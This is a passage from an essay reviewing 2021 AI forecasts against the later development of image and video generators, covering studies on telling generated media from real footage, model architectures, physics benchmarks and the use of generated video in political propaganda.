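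Memorised prompts don't explain all of GPT-4o's success. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten changed the details of two prompts that Marcus had used in 2022, asking for a horse riding a cowboy and a new arrangement of coloured blocks, and ChatGPT drew both correctly. Marcus also got a correct picture when the prompt put a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, held by a scientist at a nightclub. But Alexander's follow-up, which combined the fox, lipstick, basketball, raven and key with a newspaper headline, came out slightly wrong. GPT-4o had clearly learned to combine a few elements in new ways, but it became unreliable with more elements or stranger objects.

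The limit has moved since then. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Ten months later, Images 2.0 drew a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. According to Willison, the model also added a road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which was not in the prompt. A single picture that someone chose to share is little evidence of reliability, but the scene is a harder version of Marcus's example.

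### Telling generated images from photographs

Surge AI's raters judged whether a picture matched its prompt, not whether it could pass for a photograph. Generated faces became realistic before other generated pictures did. In a study published in February 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from synthetic ones. The participants were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that specialised in one subject at a time, so the result shows what was possible for faces two months before DALL-E 2, but not for pictures in general.

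In 2025 Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft published a much larger experiment covering a wider range of subjects. In an online quiz, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images as real or AI-generated. They were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with portraits and worse with landscapes. The participants had chosen to take the quiz and were looking for fakes, so people scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice fewer. The quiz came before Nano Banana Pro and Images 2.0, so the figure may well be lower for the models of late 2026.

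### Hendrycks's forecast for 2023

Hendrycks had expected models to fool people reliably with pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes by 2023. In March 2023, many people on social media mistook a Midjourney image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket for a photograph.

Scores on ImageNet were improving too. Researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A perfect match would score 0. The best diffusion model of May 2021 scored 3.94 at 256 by 256 pixels, and a diffusion transformer scored 2.27 in December 2022. But a low distance does not prove that the pictures would fool people. George Stein and colleagues compared such measures with human judgements in 2023 and found that none matched them closely.

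The words "reliably" and "all" make the forecast hard to meet. ImageNet's classes include menus, crossword puzzles and websites, which need legible text, and the generators of 2023 often garbled text. Hendrycks was therefore probably wrong about the date if the forecast is read strictly, but about right if it only requires convincing pictures of most animals, landscapes and everyday objects. He also deserves more credit on this subject than Kokotajlo, who made no forecast about it.

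## Generated video from Make-A-Video to Sora and Veo

AI video generators opened to the public about a year after image generators. Midjourney opened in July 2022, and the first version of Runway's Gen-2 followed in June 2023. OpenAI took more than two years, dropping the waiting list for DALL-E 2 in September 2022 and releasing its video generator, Sora, in December 2024. Kokotajlo's 2021 post mentions neither kind of product. These omissions make the post a weaker history of the period but don't lower its accuracy score. Leaving out video was more excusable, because video generation was much further behind image generation in August 2021.

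### Releases from 2022 to 2026

| Model | Company | Announced | Open to the public | Longest clip | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video | Meta | 29 September 2022 | No | 76 frames | No |
| Imagen Video | Google | 5 October 2022 | No | About 5 seconds | No |
| Gen-2 | Runway | 20 March 2023 | June 2023 | 4 seconds | No |
| Pika 1.0 | Pika | 28 November 2023 | December 2023 | 3 seconds | No |
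| Sora | OpenAI | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 60 seconds shown, 20 released | No |
| Veo | Google | 14 May 2024 | Selected testers only at first | Over 60 seconds shown | No |
| Kling | Kuaishou | June 2024 | July 2024, worldwide | 2 minutes shown, 10 seconds released | No |
| Veo 3 | Google | 20 May 2025 | Same day, for US subscribers | 8 seconds | Yes |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | 30 September 2025 | Same day, by invitation in the US and Canada | 10 seconds | Yes |
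| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | February 2026 | February 2026, in China | 15 seconds | Yes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 5 November 2026 | Same day | 15 seconds | Yes |

Google and Meta had working systems in 2022 but kept them private. Google withheld Imagen Video because its filters caught much of the explicit and violent material in tests but not social biases and stereotypes, and The Decoder reported that Meta gave similar reasons for holding back Make-A-Video. The first public tools therefore came from small companies such as Runway and Pika, and they were crude. The best-known AI clip of 2023, made with an open model from Alibaba, shows a badly distorted Will Smith eating spaghetti.

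Companies also demonstrated much longer clips than their customers could make. OpenAI showed Sora making a minute of video in February 2024. Ten months later, according to BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public*, subscribers paying $200 a month could make clips of up to 20 seconds, and those paying $20 got five seconds.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the research team would continue simulating the physical world for use in robotics. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for outside developers' access. By October OpenAI was apparently reconsidering, judging by the title of The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To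 Revive Sora*. The newsletter noted that Google and xAI had continued to work on video in the meantime.

Google now sells the newest of the major systems, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that it makes clips 50% longer than its predecessor's and that users can edit them through conversation. Google also still offers Veo 3.1, from October 2025. The main Chinese competitors are Kling and ByteDance's Seedance. *Sora API終了はいつ？* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for customers who need to replace Sora, suggested both, along with Veo.

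### What video adds to image generation

A video generator has to draw many pictures that agree with one another. A spotted dog must keep the same spots from frame to frame, even after it walks behind a tree. It must also move like a dog, and if the video has sound, the bark must come when the mouth opens.

*Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on generating video, gives two reasons why video had fallen behind images. Video is more complex, and the web has billions of captioned pictures but no comparable supply of captioned videos. The researchers got around this shortage by training their system on 2.3 billion captioned images to learn what things look like, and on about 20 million uncaptioned clips to learn how things move.

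The system made a clip in three stages:

1. A diffusion model produced 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. A second network filled each of the 15 gaps with four new frames, for a total of 76.
3. Two more networks enlarged the frames to 256 by 256 pixels and then to 768 by 768.

The researchers began with an image generator and added layers that pass information between frames. Before they trained those layers, the system produced 16 pictures that each matched the caption but did not form a continuous video. Enlarging the frames also risked flicker, because a network that enlarges a picture has to invent detail, which can change from frame to frame. The final enlarging network could not process several frames together within the available memory, so the researchers gave every frame the same starting noise to keep the invented detail similar.

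Google's system worked in much the same way. *Imagen Video* describes a first stage that generated 16 frames at 40 by 24 pixels and three frames per second. Further diffusion models then increased the resolution to 1280 by 768 pixels and the frame rate to 24 frames per second.

### How Sora uses a transformer

Sora is a diffusion model that uses a transformer to remove noise. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the main steps. One network compresses a video in both space and time. The program then cuts the compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a short stretch of time. The transformer takes these patches as its tokens and removes noise from them much as an image generator does, except that it learns to predict the clean patches rather than the noise. To make a new clip, it starts from a grid of random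 patches.

The grid's dimensions set the video's shape and length, so the same model can make a tall clip for a phone or a wide one for a television. A grid one frame deep gives a still image. To make up for the shortage of captions, OpenAI trained another model to write detailed descriptions of all its training videos.

Sora's transformer works on the whole clip at once. Members of the Sora team argued in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that this avoids the gradual loss of quality in systems that make one frame after another. It also makes long clips expensive. The number of tokens is:

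tokens = (frames ÷ frames per patch) × (height ÷ patch height) × (width ÷ patch width)

OpenAI has not published Sora's patch size. If each patch covers four frames and 16 by 16 pixels, a five-second clip of 1280 by 720 pixels at 16 frames per second needs 20 × 45 × 80 = 72,000 tokens. The first DALL-E used 1,024 for a picture. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, which takes about 5.2 billion comparisons in each layer at each step. A ten-second clip has twice as many tokens and needs about 20.7 billion comparisons.

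Engineers have found ways to reduce the computation needed to generate video. *HiStream* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the noise at low resolution, generates video in chunks with a fixed amount of memory for earlier frames, and uses fewer steps for later chunks. Its fastest version ran 107.5 times as fast as the comparison system. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash视频模型* (2026), Google charges $0.07 per second for 720p video, 30% less than before. At that rate, a 15-second clip costs $1.05 and an hour of footage would cost $252.

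### What Sora means for the multimodal forecast

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to have large transformers trained on images and video by the end of 2022. Sora is a transformer trained on images and video, but OpenAI announced it more than 13 months after that date and has never disclosed its size. The 2021 post gave better chatbots as the reason for training on video, and Sora cannot hold a conversation.

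Google's Phenaki, announced in October 2022, was a closer match on timing. It is a transformer that generates video by filling in missing tokens. *Long-Form Videos from Text Stories* reports that its developers trained it on 15 million captioned videos and about 450 million captioned images. It had 1.8 billion parameters, about 1/97 as many as GPT-3. The kind of model in the forecast could therefore already make films in 2022, but Phenaki does not support the forecast's claim about size.

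The idea behind the forecast, that a model becomes more capable by learning from video, has better support. In September 2025 Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 visual puzzles that nobody had trained it to solve. In one, it was shown a picture of a small maze and had to generate a video of an object moving to the exit without crossing a wall. It managed this at least once in ten attempts for 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Allowing ten attempts makes the model look better than it is, but the improvement between versions is large. So far this ability has mostly been limited to video generators.

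Google has also begun to build video generation into its general-purpose models, as it did with images. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* lists Gemini Omni, with the slogan "Create anything from anything", beside the main Gemini model and puts Veo among the specialised models. The menu doesn't prove that a single network handles every medium, but if the post's multimodal transformers imply models that generate video as well as take it as input, Kokotajlo gets the same partial credit here as for images.

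### Quality and remaining failures

Resolution and sound have improved much more than length. Make-A-Video produced silent clips of 768 by 768 pixels. Sora could make 1080p video on release, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash can enlarge a finished clip to 4K. Veo 3 added speech and sound effects in May 2025, and Sora 2 did the same four months later. But the longest clip Google's new model makes in one go is a quarter as long as the one OpenAI showed in February 2024.

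Consistency over time has visibly improved. In an early Sora demonstration, two pirate ships fight inside a cup of coffee, and *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted that the cup's rim rises out of the waves after the camera has moved past it. On the day of Sora's release, Willison (2024) asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle, and halfway through the clip the pelican was suddenly cycling the other way. Google now advertises a 15-second shot, generated from one photograph of a fashion model and pictures of clothes, in which she turns all the way round in three outfits. Companies pick their best examples for a launch, so the shot shows that the system can produce this result, but not how often it does.

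Physics has been harder for video models to get right. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that Sora could not show glass shattering properly and that food did not always change when someone ate it. In *Sora is here* (2024), the company warned customers that the released version "often generates unrealistic physics". *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes some progress. When a basketball player missed a shot in older generated videos, the ball might jump into the hoop anyway to fit the prompt, but in Sora 2 it would bounce off the backboard. OpenAI added that the new model still made plenty of mistakes.

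Physics-IQ, published in January 2025 by Saman Motamed and colleagues, tests how well video models predict simple physical events. The researchers filmed 66 events, such as falling dominoes and spreading liquids, twice from each of three angles, which gave 396 eight-second clips. A model saw either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that footage, and had to generate the remaining five seconds. A score of 100% meant that its version matched the real film as closely as the second real take did. The best model, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5%, and Sora scored 10%.

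Sora's clips nevertheless looked the most real. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right about Sora only 56% of the time, little better than guessing. A clip can evidently look real while showing something that could not happen. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Sora, which received a single frame, while the best version of VideoPoet received several, which showed how things were moving. The test also came before Veo 3 and Sora 2.

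In VideoPhy-2, from March 2025, Hritik Bansal and colleagues asked people whether generated clips followed their prompts and obeyed everyday physics. The prompts covered 200 kinds of action, including sports and tool use. On the harder prompts, the best model, Alibaba's Wan 2.1, met both conditions 22% of the time. Wan 2.1's successors have surely improved on that, but it is unclear by how much.

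Most people now find it hard to tell a short generated clip from filmed footage. In a test that Runway published in January 2026, 1,043 people watched five-second clips, some real and some generated by its Gen-4.5 model, and classified 57% correctly. Only about one in ten did clearly better than chance. Runway was testing its own product, and five seconds gives a viewer little time to notice a mistake. *Video Reality Test*, a December 2025 study, used close-up films of people cutting, tapping or squeezing objects to make soothing sounds. Experts were right 81% of the time, whereas the best AI detector was right 56% of the time on clips from Veo 3.1. These results suggest that generated clips can fool casual viewers but still contain errors that experts can find.

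### Forecasters who made predictions about video

In *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, posted on 6 October 2023, the LessWrong user HunterJay predicted that by 2026 fully automated video would be realistic and better than DALL-E 3's images, but would start to look strange after "reasonably short snippets (<60s)" unless a person intervened. He gave each of his guesses a probability of about 40% to 70%.

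In January 2025 a commenter told HunterJay that Veo 2 had already passed DALL-E 3 in quality and would probably reach 60 seconds that year. HunterJay agreed that he had underestimated video. A friend had warned him of this before he published, and he had raised his forecast, but not enough. A year later he was happier with it. As he had predicted, full-length generated video had not taken off in 2025, and he thought he had been right to expect more from coding than from video. The products of late 2026 also fit his forecast quite well. They make realistic clips, and the longest last well under a minute. Price may explain part of that limit, so the limit doesn't by itself show that longer clips would look strange.

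Ajeya Cotra, whose work on training costs Kokotajlo had used in 2021, made two forecasts in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Both concerned what AI could do by 31 December from a prompt of one paragraph:

- She gave an 80% chance to a four-minute video with at least two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and "no glaringly obvious visual incoherence or degeneracy".
- She gave about a 20% chance to a film of more than ten minutes that she could not easily tell from the short films shown at festivals.

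Cotra reviewed both predictions on 13 August 2026 with help from the AI models Fable and Sol, and found that neither had come true. Several start-ups advertised something like the four-minute film, and Fable initially classed one as a success, but the best examples the models found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she judged video "roughly on track" and expected the easier target to be met by the end of the year. She also thought she had set the two targets too close together, since getting four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film.

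Generating four minutes of footage costs $16.80 at Google's price, so a system could make the whole film ten times for $168. The obstacle is making sixteen 15-second clips that fit together. If each clip had a 95% chance of containing no obvious error, and errors were independent, all sixteen would be clean only 44% of the time. At 99%, they would all be clean 85% of the time. A system can remake a bad clip, but only if it notices the error.

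HunterJay and Cotra had an easier task than Kokotajlo, who wrote more than a year before Make-A-Video. HunterJay was forecasting about three years ahead and could already try Runway's product, while Cotra was forecasting less than a year ahead and could compare Veo 3 with Sora 2. Their predictions show how to make video forecasts that others can check, but they don't show that either forecaster would have done better than Kokotajlo in August 2021.

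### Video and the forecast of AI propaganda

In the post, Kokotajlo forecast AI propaganda in the form of text, feeds and chatbots, but generated video would also have suited the forecast. He told Collier in 2026 that he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, which did appear, but less than he had feared.

He was unsure why. He usually said that governments, companies and parties had been slow to use the technology, but in the interview he began to doubt that explanation. He also suggested that technology companies had become less willing to influence debate through moderation, so their opponents had less reason to build a separate internet. He did not rule out that the effect was as large as he had predicted and nobody had noticed, since people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

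Politicians and propagandists have used generated video. In October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. That same month, the US Senate Republicans' campaign arm published an advertisement in which a generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke words that the real Schumer had said in an interview with a news site. Donald Trump posted a generated clip of himself wearing a crown, flying a jet and dumping brown sludge on protesters. The clip was meant to mock them, and viewers were unlikely to mistake it for news footage.

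Making deceptive clips has also become easy. In October 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked Sora 2 to make videos supporting 20 false claims, and it did so for 16. The test didn't measure how many people would see or believe the clips.

Video may not change minds much more than text does. In experiments published in 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans political messages, some as videos and others as written transcripts. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the events had happened, but it changed their opinions only slightly more than a transcript did. The messages were not AI-generated, and a convincing fake could do harm by making people believe in an event that never happened. Still, Kokotajlo had already overestimated propaganda when he wrote only about text. Including generated video would have better matched the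 form that political persuasion took, but might well have led him to exaggerate its effects further.
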